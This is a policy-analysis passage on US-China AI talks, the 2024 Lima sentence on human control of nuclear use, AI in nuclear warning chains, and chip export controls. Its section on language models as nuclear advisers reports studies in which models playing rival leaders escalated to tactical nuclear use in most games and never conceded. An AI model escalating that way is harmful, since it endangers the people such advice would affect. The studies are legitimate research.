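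Sullivan described the outcome more weakly, telling reporters that he and his hosts had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks", according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). So the agreement in principle dates from late August 2024, and Beijing was the side that called it an agreement. This is slightly at odds with accounts in which eager Americans pursued indifferent Chinese officials. However, the phrase "an appropriate time" left Beijing free to postpone the talks.

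No date followed, and neither government explained why. The American election was ten weeks away, and Sullivan said the Chinese recognised that elections and transitions were sensitive periods. Chinese officials might well have preferred to wait until they knew who would be president in January. If the election was the reason for the delay, it did not stop all talks between the two countries. According to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the President's Meeting* (2024), a working group on military crisis communications met in late October, and officers from the two countries held their maritime safety talks in early November.

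The dispute over Taiwan does not explain the missing second round well either. China agreed to a second round of AI talks six weeks after it suspended arms-control talks, and Washington had made no concession on arms sales to Taiwan in between.

Technology restrictions fit the evidence better. Wang urged Sullivan to end the "suppression" of Chinese trade and technology. At the briefing where he announced the second round, Yang named China's right to development as one of four red lines and complained that American controls had become limitless. Sullivan described a "vigorous give-and-take" on the subject that ended without agreement. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) states that "chips for safety", meaning looser export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024. Without a bargain of that kind, a second meeting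 would probably have gone much like the first. This explanation is an inference, and no official on either side has publicly given it as the reason.

The second round does not seem to have been a priority in Washington by November. Three days before Lima, a senior official told reporters on the background call that the two sides had begun "difficult but productive" conversations about AI, but did not mention a second round at any point during the call. Asked what Biden most wanted from his last meeting with Xi, the official said there was no long list of deliverables and the aim was to keep existing channels working, "law enforcement and mil-mil in particular". AI had been the third priority at Woodside, alongside those two.

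### The October memorandum

In October Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. It explicitly barred using AI to get around existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons, according to *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024). The memorandum was an instruction to American agencies, so it needed no Chinese consent and a later president could withdraw it. But the administration had now put the principle in writing twice, first in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and would give up nothing by repeating it alongside Xi.

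### Negotiating the nuclear sentence

The United States had been asking China and the other nuclear powers for a similar commitment since at least June 2023. In a speech that month, Sullivan suggested that the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council might require "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons", Deccan Herald reported. He also wanted them to warn each other before test-launching ballistic missiles. At the time, Chinese officials refused to discuss limits on their nuclear programme, which the Pentagon thought could produce up to 1,500 weapons by 2035.

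Sullivan's wording was much broader than the wording the presidents eventually used, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has published the drafts, so it is impossible to say who removed the rest or when.

Sullivan's own account of the bargaining, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), is the fullest. The sentence took more than a year to negotiate, even though, as he concedes, hardly any reasonable person would argue for handing nuclear weapons to AI. One of the two reasons he gives for the delay is that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk.

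The other reason is that Russia, China's partner, had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. If China accepted it in a bilateral deal, the two would be disagreeing publicly. That was awkward for Beijing in 2024, when Washington was pressing it hard over its support for Russia's defence industry, a complaint Biden raised with Xi at the same meeting in Lima.

Sullivan has an obvious interest in making the result look hard-won, and no Chinese negotiator has given an account of the talks. But China's behaviour elsewhere supports the claim that Beijing was reluctant. At Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had refused that autumn to endorse a text from a Seoul conference with similar language on nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese, but said the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did, according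 to the White House.

This answer may also help explain why, before Woodside, the South China Morning Post predicted a "landmark agreement". If the negotiation lasted more than a year, it had started by the time of that summit, so the newspaper's sources may have been describing a real American proposal that Xi was not yet ready to accept, at least on nuclear weapons.

It remains unclear why Xi accepted it a year later. The form may have helped, since a line in a summit readout commits a government to less than a declaration it has to endorse by name. Both governments also put the line in their paragraph on AI, so China could mention nuclear weapons without reopening the arms-control consultations it had suspended in July.

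### The texts of 16 November

Biden and Xi met for about 90 minutes at Xi's hotel in Lima but issued no joint statement. The White House readout had three sentences on AI. China published two texts in English. The main one, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), went online first. A spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed about three and a half hours later.

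| | White House readout | China's main readout | China's later overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk in general | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Verb in the nuclear sentence | The leaders "affirmed the need" | The presidents "stressed the need" | The presidents "affirmed the need" |
| What is needed | "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Identical | Identical |
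| Risks of military AI | "consider carefully the potential risks" | Absent | "seriously consider potential risks" |
| How to develop military AI | "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | With "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The eleven words on what is needed are the same in all three texts, so the negotiators seem to have agreed on them in English. The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" matters less than it seems, because a translator probably added "stressed". In the Chinese version of the main readout, which Han and Yang filed for the state news agency Xinhua, the nuclear point is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance and has no verb of its own that corresponds to "stressed".

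In all three texts, the wording on human control of nuclear weapons omits AI, so the reader has to infer from the surrounding text that the alternative to human control is a machine. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made this explicit with the statement that humans should have control "instead of AI".

The omissions from China's main readout are more telling. Apart from the nuclear clause, its account of what the presidents agreed on AI covers only cooperation and "AI for good for all", without mentioning AI safety or military AI. The later overview included both, so China did acknowledge the second American sentence, but readers of the main text alone would not have known that the presidents had discussed armed forces' use of AI. News reports obscured these omissions. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* quoted both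 American sentences and then reported that the Chinese summary "echoed this point".

The sentence on military AI is weaker than the nuclear one, which at least specifies a decision that humans should control. "Prudent and responsible" has no agreed test, and each government already described its own conduct in roughly those terms. China had asked states to develop military AI prudently in its 2021 paper, and the United States had used "responsible" in the title of its Political Declaration. The sentence seems to combine the two. Both versions apply it to developing the technology but not to using it, so an air force could use a carefully built drone carelessly without contradicting the text. Neither version mentions autonomous weapons.

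### The legal standing of the statement

The Lima statement consists of matching passages in summaries that the two governments wrote separately. It is not a treaty, and neither president signed it. It expresses the opinion that humans need to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither state promised to do or refrain from anything. Sullivan nevertheless called it an agreement, and China's overview listed it among the meeting's "common understandings".

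The presidents set up no inspections, no exchange of information and no body to discuss what the statement's terms mean. A government that suspected the other of automating part of its launch procedure could complain, but the statement provides no process for doing so and no right to an answer. The readouts do not mention the second round of AI talks that China had announced in August, which would have been the obvious place to continue the discussion.

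In Lima, Sullivan distinguished the statement from arms control, which he told reporters deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He called the statement "nuclear risk reduction", meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He did not predict further steps and said it would be up to China whether to take them.

Sullivan's 2023 speech also raised the idea of notifying other countries before missile launches. In 2024, the United States and China each gave advance notice of an intercontinental missile launch for the first time, according to the official on the November background call. No treaty required this either. Launch notification is a more practical measure because a missile test is visible, so each side can tell whether the other gave a warning, while neither can see from outside whether a person or a program controls a decision inside the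 other's command system.

### First step or restatement?

Sullivan defended the statement on the grounds that the two governments had agreed at all. He told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said. In 2026 he called Lima "a breaking of the seal" in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

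Others also rated the Lima statement highly by the standards of the time. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the bilateral talks' results modest and the Lima statement the most significant advance among them. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* found that the American readout largely repeated the previous year's and that the nuclear sentence was the one notable development. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never said this before.

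The sceptical view is that each side only restated what it already intended, since neither was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. Much of the evidence for this comes from Sullivan's own remarks. The view is plainly right about the United States, which had made a stronger pledge in 2022. It is probably right about China too, although China had published so little about its nuclear command system that outsiders could not compare the statement with an existing policy.

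The Lima statement did almost nothing to limit weapons. It was more valuable as evidence that Beijing would accept an American proposal that Russia opposed, only four months after cutting off arms-control talks. Xi had also endorsed a principle that other governments could now cite to China. This was a real but small gain, and its lasting value depended on further agreements.

Biden had two months left in office. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter in Lima asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI.

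## What human control over nuclear use covers and leaves out

The Lima sentence concerns only a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents did not mention the sensors, software and people involved before and after that decision. These are under the most strain when a government believes that missiles are on their way and must decide whether to fire back before they land.

### From the first signal to the launch

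The table below follows such a case through the chain.

| Step | What AI could do | What the two states are known to do | Does the Lima sentence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing: satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight | Tell a missile from sunlight, a fire or a space launch | Both run warning satellites and large radars; China's network is newer | No |
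| Warning: the system alerts its crew | Select the signals that trigger an alarm | The United States looks for agreement between satellites and radars; China is expanding its warning network | No |
| Assessment: officers judge whether the attack is real, how big it is and where it is heading | Combine sensor data with intelligence and estimate the odds | US commanders want AI to speed up analysis; Chinese military writers discuss similar uses | No |
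| Preparing options: staff set out possible responses | Draft, rank or discard plans | US officers offer the president plans written in advance; China keeps its procedure secret | No |
| Decision: the leader chooses whether to use nuclear weapons | Recommend a choice, or make it | The US president alone can give the order; in China the forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs | Yes |
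| Sending the order | Route the message around damaged links and check that it is genuine | The United States sends coded orders over several networks; China keeps its methods secret | Only by implication |
| Launch: crews verify the order and fire | Update targets or run the launch sequence | US rules require at least two people to act together; China has published little | Only by implication |

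The sentence applies to the last two steps only by implication. If a program sent a launch order that no leader had given, forces would fire without a human decision, which the presidents plainly meant to rule out. But software that transmits a genuine order faster, or runs the launch sequence once the order arrives, is compatible with what they affirmed.

Neither government has disclosed which AI systems, if any, it has placed in this chain. RSIS finds that nuclear-armed states are consistently reluctant to reveal details of their command systems. The United States has at least described its intentions. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said AI should help leaders decide faster and with better information but must never decide for them. That is consistent with the Lima sentence and leaves room for AI at almost every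 other step. Articles by Chinese officers show what they are thinking about, which may differ from what their military has installed.

The sentence also leaves open when the human must decide. Suppose a leader orders in peacetime that missiles launch automatically if satellites and radars both indicate an attack and contact with the capital is lost. A human has made the decision, but months before anyone knew the facts. An operator who sends a drone to attack any radar of a certain model also decides before knowing all the facts. Most people would probably say the leader's standing order breaks the spirit of the Lima statement, but the text doesn't settle the question.

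### How much an alarm proves

An example with invented numbers shows why the steps before the decision matter. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000, and a satellite system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over a billion such days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the satellites would detect 990 of them. They would also give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of all alarms would be real.

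The satellites in this example are quite accurate, but real attacks are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Now add a radar that works independently, also detects 99% of attacks, and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. It would confirm about 980 of the 990 real alarms but only about 100 of the 100,000 false ones. When the two systems agree, the attack is real in 980 cases out of 1,080, or about 91%. In symbols, if *p* is the chance of an attack, *d* each system's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real is:

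*p* × *d*₁ × *d*₂ ÷ (*p* × *d*₁ × *d*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ × *f*₂)

Multiplying the two false-alarm rates is correct only if the systems' errors are unrelated. Suppose both systems send their raw data to the same AI model, and whatever makes the model mistakenly detect missiles in the satellite images also makes it detect them in the radar data. The radar would then confirm every false alarm from the satellites, and the chance of both being wrong would be about 1%. Even if only some of the errors overlapped, that chance would be much higher than the multiplied rate.

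| Share of the satellites' false alarms that the radar feed repeats because of the shared model | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

A better model would not necessarily solve the problem. If the AI cut the satellites' false alarms tenfold but repeated all the remaining ones in the radar feed, a confirmed alarm would be real only 9% of the time, far less often than with two older systems that err independently. If the same AI processed only the satellite data, the figure would rise to 99%. The main objection to AI in nuclear warning is therefore to using the same AI for both satellite and radar data.

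How much leaders should trust an alarm also depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. In a grave crisis, they might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000. If they were right, a single satellite alarm would be real about 91% of the time. If fear had led them to overestimate the danger, they would trust the alarm far more than they should.

In the case where the leader relies on the shared model, an officer reports that satellites and radar agree, and the leader approves retaliation. A human has made the decision, as the Lima wording requires. But the leader thinks the warning has a 91% chance of being correct when the true chance is 1%, and almost anyone in that position might have approved. To control the outcome, the leader would need a way to discover the error, such as a sensor whose data the model does not process, and enough time to use it.

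### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre outside Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He told them it was false, though by his own account he was far from sure. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing.

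Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had registered on the satellites' sensors as rocket flames. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have rejected the warning without his help, so popular accounts overstate his role when they credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war. But unlike the satellite software, he had some common sense about how a nuclear war would begin and data from a separate set of radars. If one faulty program had processed both the satellite and radar feeds and shown five missiles on each, he would have had only his guess about American strategy to go on.

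A modern AI system might have recognised the glare. But RSIS points out that developers have little data to train or test a model for nuclear command, and that a model that does well in simulations may still struggle in real operations. The 1983 alarm came from an unusual alignment of sun, clouds and satellite, which developers could easily have left out of a training set. RSIS also warns that an enemy could corrupt the training data to make the system ignore particular threats, and that the owner might not notice until a crisis.

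### No first use and launch on warning

Petrov's superiors could wait for the radars. How long a government can wait depends on what it plans to do if the warning is true.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The United States has made no such promise. For decades China's forces suited the pledge. The arsenal was small, analysts believe that China stored most warheads apart from the missiles, and it planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. A country with such a plan can easily survive a false alarm, because no warheads land and its leaders soon learn, without relying on software, that the warning was wrong.

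Under a launch-on-warning posture, a country fires when its sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads can destroy its missiles. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces have described a move toward this posture since 2020, with new warning satellites and radars and more than 300 new missile silos. Silos are easy for an enemy to find, so the missiles in them may not survive unless China launches them before the incoming warheads hit. China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 in January 2024, compared with 3,708 in the US arsenal, according to estimates that RSIS cites.

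China can argue that launch on warning is consistent with its no-first-use policy because the enemy would already have fired. That is true if the warning is correct, but if it is false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons, even though its leaders had intended never to do so.

American intelligence also doubts that the pledge would hold under extreme pressure. In October 2024, according to CEPA, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces, or if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the regime. These are American estimates of a rival's thinking, and Beijing had recently repeated its pledge.

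A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Detecting the launch, assessing it and sending an order take up much of that time, so a leader might have only a few minutes to decide. The United States has kept the option of launching under attack since the Cold War, and its president faces the same time pressure.

The best argument for using AI in warning and assessment is that leaders have so little time to decide. If software does in seconds what took analysts five minutes, the leader has five more minutes to think or call the other side. But commanders might use the saved time to plan for a faster launch, and RSIS fears that faster AI output will leave less room for human deliberation and diplomacy. A leader with only four minutes will also find it harder to question what is on the screen.

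### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the habit of trusting automated output over contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in aviation, medical diagnosis and other settings. People miss problems that a system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when the advice is wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested future officers for the second kind of error. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 policy on autonomous weapons. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point were shown pictures of aircraft and had either 10 or 7 seconds to judge whether each was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with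 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022.

Some of the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. In the easier rounds, where the picture had enough detail to expose the error, the cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets had learned about AI in their training, though the experiment cannot show that the training made the difference. Their result is encouraging, but following wrong advice one time in twelve when the right answer was visible would still be a poor record in a nuclear warning centre.

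The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. It is reasonable to trust a tested system more, but any nuclear warning system will come with a similar assurance. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The crew of a system that has worked well for years may therefore be the least likely to notice when it fails.

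A person with the final say can also cause a disaster by rejecting correct advice from a machine. Cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials that the researchers analysed, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

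The experiment provides little evidence of how a trained crew would behave when missiles appeared to be in the air. The cadets were students earning a little course credit, and the experiment did not test whether they would notice an attack that the AI had missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, possible remedies include teaching users what to expect of a system and getting them to think slowly and deliberately. Slow deliberation would be hard under launch on warning.

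### Language models as nuclear advisers

AI could also influence a leader by suggesting what to do. Two 2026 studies tested how language models choose in fictional nuclear crises, and their results seemed very different.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

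Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a random "accident" built into the game escalated an already extreme move by GPT-5.2.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so their other features may explain part of the change. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not thinking time. The result still gives some reason to worry about AI advice in a crisis where delay seems likely to lead to defeat.

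*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. Eight American and Chinese models gave about 380,000 multiple-choice answers to thousands of variations of 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between the models cannot fully explain the gap. The format probably matters more. Jensen and colleagues asked one question at a time, while Payne's models fought a long contest against an opponent that could deceive them. A government that tested an AI adviser only with single questions could get a reassuring result but learn little about how it behaves after fifteen turns of a war it is losing.

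Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect the countries' actual doctrines. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

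Neither government has said that it lets a language model draft nuclear options. Newer models may also behave differently from the ones in these studies. Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on the same questions, so their study does not show whether human advisers would be more consistent. But the Lima sentence would not cover a model that drafted nuclear options, as long as a person made the final choice.

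### Why compliance is hard to check

Analysts can count silos in satellite images, and inspectors can count missiles, because both are large and take a long time to build. An engineer can replace a program in minutes without changing how the computer looks. Inspectors who saw an officer at a console with a key would still not know whether a hidden setting let the system proceed without the officer.

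Seeing the code would give inspectors only limited assurance. They could compute a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters derived from a program, and later check that the copy in use still matched, but they would have to trust the machine that reported the fingerprint. Neither state is likely to show a rival the software of its nuclear forces anyway, since the rival could exploit any flaw its inspectors found. A trained AI model is even harder to check because it contains no list of rules to read, and inspectors cannot test it in every situation it might encounter. The inconsistent answers that Jensen and colleagues recorded show that one successful test would prove little.

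Even perfect knowledge of the software would not be enough to verify human control, which depends on whether the leader has the time, information and freedom to say no. More modest measures could still be useful. The two governments could explain in general terms how many independent sensors they require before they treat a warning as confirmed, or tell each other about false alarms. The scholars and retired officers who met in Thailand took a similar approach to conventional weapons when they drafted standards for testing and accident investigation. Such measures would not prove that humans are in control, but they would give each side something more specific than the Lima sentence to compare with the other's behaviour.

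### The votes at the United Nations

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution drafted by Mexico, tried to extend human control beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons. It took note of the Lima sentence, then demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that systems with AI will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

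The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS reported that the United States voted against it and China abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The resolution is not legally binding.

The United States explained its vote jointly with the United Kingdom and France in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on 31 October after the committee vote. The three governments objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They also restated, as a joint commitment, the 2022 US pledge of human control over the steps that inform and carry out a nuclear decision. So the United States opposed a demand for human control over the command system while repeating a pledge that calls for much of the same control.

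*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) links the American vote to the Trump administration's pursuit of AI dominance and its objection to global rules for the technology. That explanation seems more plausible than a change of mind about nuclear weapons. RSIS describes China's reasons for abstaining as similar to those of the other nuclear powers. By abstaining, Beijing neither endorsed a principle much wider than the one Xi had accepted in Lima nor opposed a text that cited his statement.

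Some objections concerned the meaning of human control. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what such control requires for nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). India abstained, arguing that states lacked a common understanding of the concepts and that AI might improve nuclear command. It accepted only that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is roughly what the US and China agreed in Lima. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some promise of this kind.

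The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Without an agreed final document, nothing the American and Chinese delegations said there about AI could become a shared commitment.

In October 2026, India repeated its position to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). By early December, 75 states at the first review of the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons had called for full human control over those weapons and warned about AI in command systems. The United States, China and the other seven nuclear-armed states boycotted that meeting, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో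 వద్దు* (2026).

Before the oral understanding on military decisions reported in November 2026, the Trump administration came closest to reaffirming the Lima principle in the joint explanation that France delivered. The US delegation referred the committee to it three days later, so it was clearly American policy. It was broader than the Lima sentence but did not mention Lima. The United States also made it with two allies, and the three countries used the same speech to criticise an unnamed nuclear power for an opaque build-up. Beijing could conclude that Washington still intended to keep humans in control of American nuclear weapons, but not that Trump considered himself party to an understanding with Xi.

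## Chip export controls and their place in the talks, 2022 to 2025

In Geneva the Chinese officials brought up American limits on chip sales, which the Americans had said before arriving were not open for discussion. The limits, then 19 months old, are export controls, which require a company to get a licence from the US government to sell certain goods abroad. The government usually refused licences for top AI chips bound for China.

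### Why frontier models need advanced chips

An AI model is a very long list of numbers. To train one, developers run huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch. Training a frontier model takes more arithmetic than a single chip could finish in a human lifetime, so developers split the work among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. The biggest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

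When a chip runs a finished model, the speed of its memory usually matters more than the speed of its arithmetic, because the chip has to read the model's numbers out of memory again for roughly every word of the answer.

A laboratory with weaker chips can often compensate by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that Chinese companies using Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation old, could match the best American training computers at about 50% higher cost. Export controls meant to hold China back therefore have to limit the number of chips as well as their quality.

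### How the rules define a controlled chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued that October, a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions at once:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more;
- it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

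Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so the score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Officials would review most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which meant refusing them unless the exporter made a convincing case for approval.

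Nvidia's A100 slightly exceeded the export control threshold. Nvidia then made the A800, a version for Chinese customers. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, the only difference was a slower link between chips.

| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second | 312 | 312 |
| Score (speed × 16) | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Link to other chips | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
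| October 2022 rule: score of 4,800 and link of 600 GB/s | Needs a licence | Exempt |
| October 2023 rule: score of 4,800, whatever the link | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

An Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 met the US government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*.

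The A800's slower link made training somewhat less convenient, but the chip could do as much arithmetic as the A100. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some chips outside its first definition could train models nearly as well as those inside it. The Bureau removed link speed from the definition and kept the performance score threshold of 4,800. Lenovo had withdrawn its A800 products by 26 October 2023, the day after the new rule appeared in the Federal Register.

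The 2023 rule also added a density test, with density defined as a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have evaded the score limit by wiring together more small chips. The rule covered any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A chip with half the A100's score, 2,496, and an area of 400 square millimetres would be covered because its density is 6.24. Companies could still ship somewhat weaker data-centre chips to China if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days.

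Nvidia redesigned its products again and had samples of the H20 by early November 2023. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density. The article also reported that the H20 ran language models more than 20% faster than the H100, a chip far over the export limits. This was possible because the rule limited arithmetic performance but not memory.

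Some Chinese companies had got around the rules by buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries or using data centres abroad. The 2023 rule therefore extended the licence requirement to many other countries. Washington was still writing rules about overseas data centres in November 2026.

### From the December 2024 rules to the H200

On 2 December 2024, 16 days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the Biden administration announced another round of chip export controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls*, the new rules covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tools and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that had made the H20 so useful. The bureau also added 140 organisations, most of them in China, to its list of foreign entities that Americans may supply only with a licence. The new rules went further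 than the October 2022 rule, which had already restricted chipmaking equipment to limit China's ability to make advanced chips.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion". It sorted countries into three groups and capped the number of chips that most of them could buy, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. It also required licences to export the weights (the trained numbers) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. In June 2026, however, it used an export control order against Anthropic's models.

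Wang and Delach write in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that the Trump administration halted H20 sales without warning in April 2025, and that some Chinese companies were vulnerable because they had built their systems around the chip. That summer, the administration reversed the decision and announced that it would approve sales.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A few weeks earlier, Trump had refused to let China have a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

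The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials would now judge applications case by case for chips scoring under 21,000, provided their memory bandwidth was also below a limit. The H200 scores 15,840. The main conditions are that:

- shipments to China of a given chip may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers;
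- exports may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips before export;
- buyers must screen their own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that a tariff on chips with the same performance accompanied the rule. The chips had to enter the United States for testing, so the tariff was probably how Washington meant to collect its share.

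The cap of one half still allows large exports. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold around two million H200s in the United States, which would allow about a million for China. The Institute for Progress calculated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would add 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut this to less than seven times, and in the worst case almost to parity. The institute favours tight controls, and its estimates vary widely with its assumptions about Chinese demand and how fully American laboratories exploit their newer chips.

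### China's replies

China responded immediately to the December 2024 rules. It said it would in principle ban exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It also promised stricter reviews of graphite exports and, following much the same reasoning as Washington, banned sales to the American military of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

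In 2025 Beijing found stronger leverage in rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, missiles and many other products. China dominates their processing. In April it began requiring export licences for seven of them in response to Trump's tariffs. In October it extended the controls to some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, and said it would review exports case by case when the buyer was making advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the October measures for a year, and Washington suspended a recent extension of its own trade blacklist.

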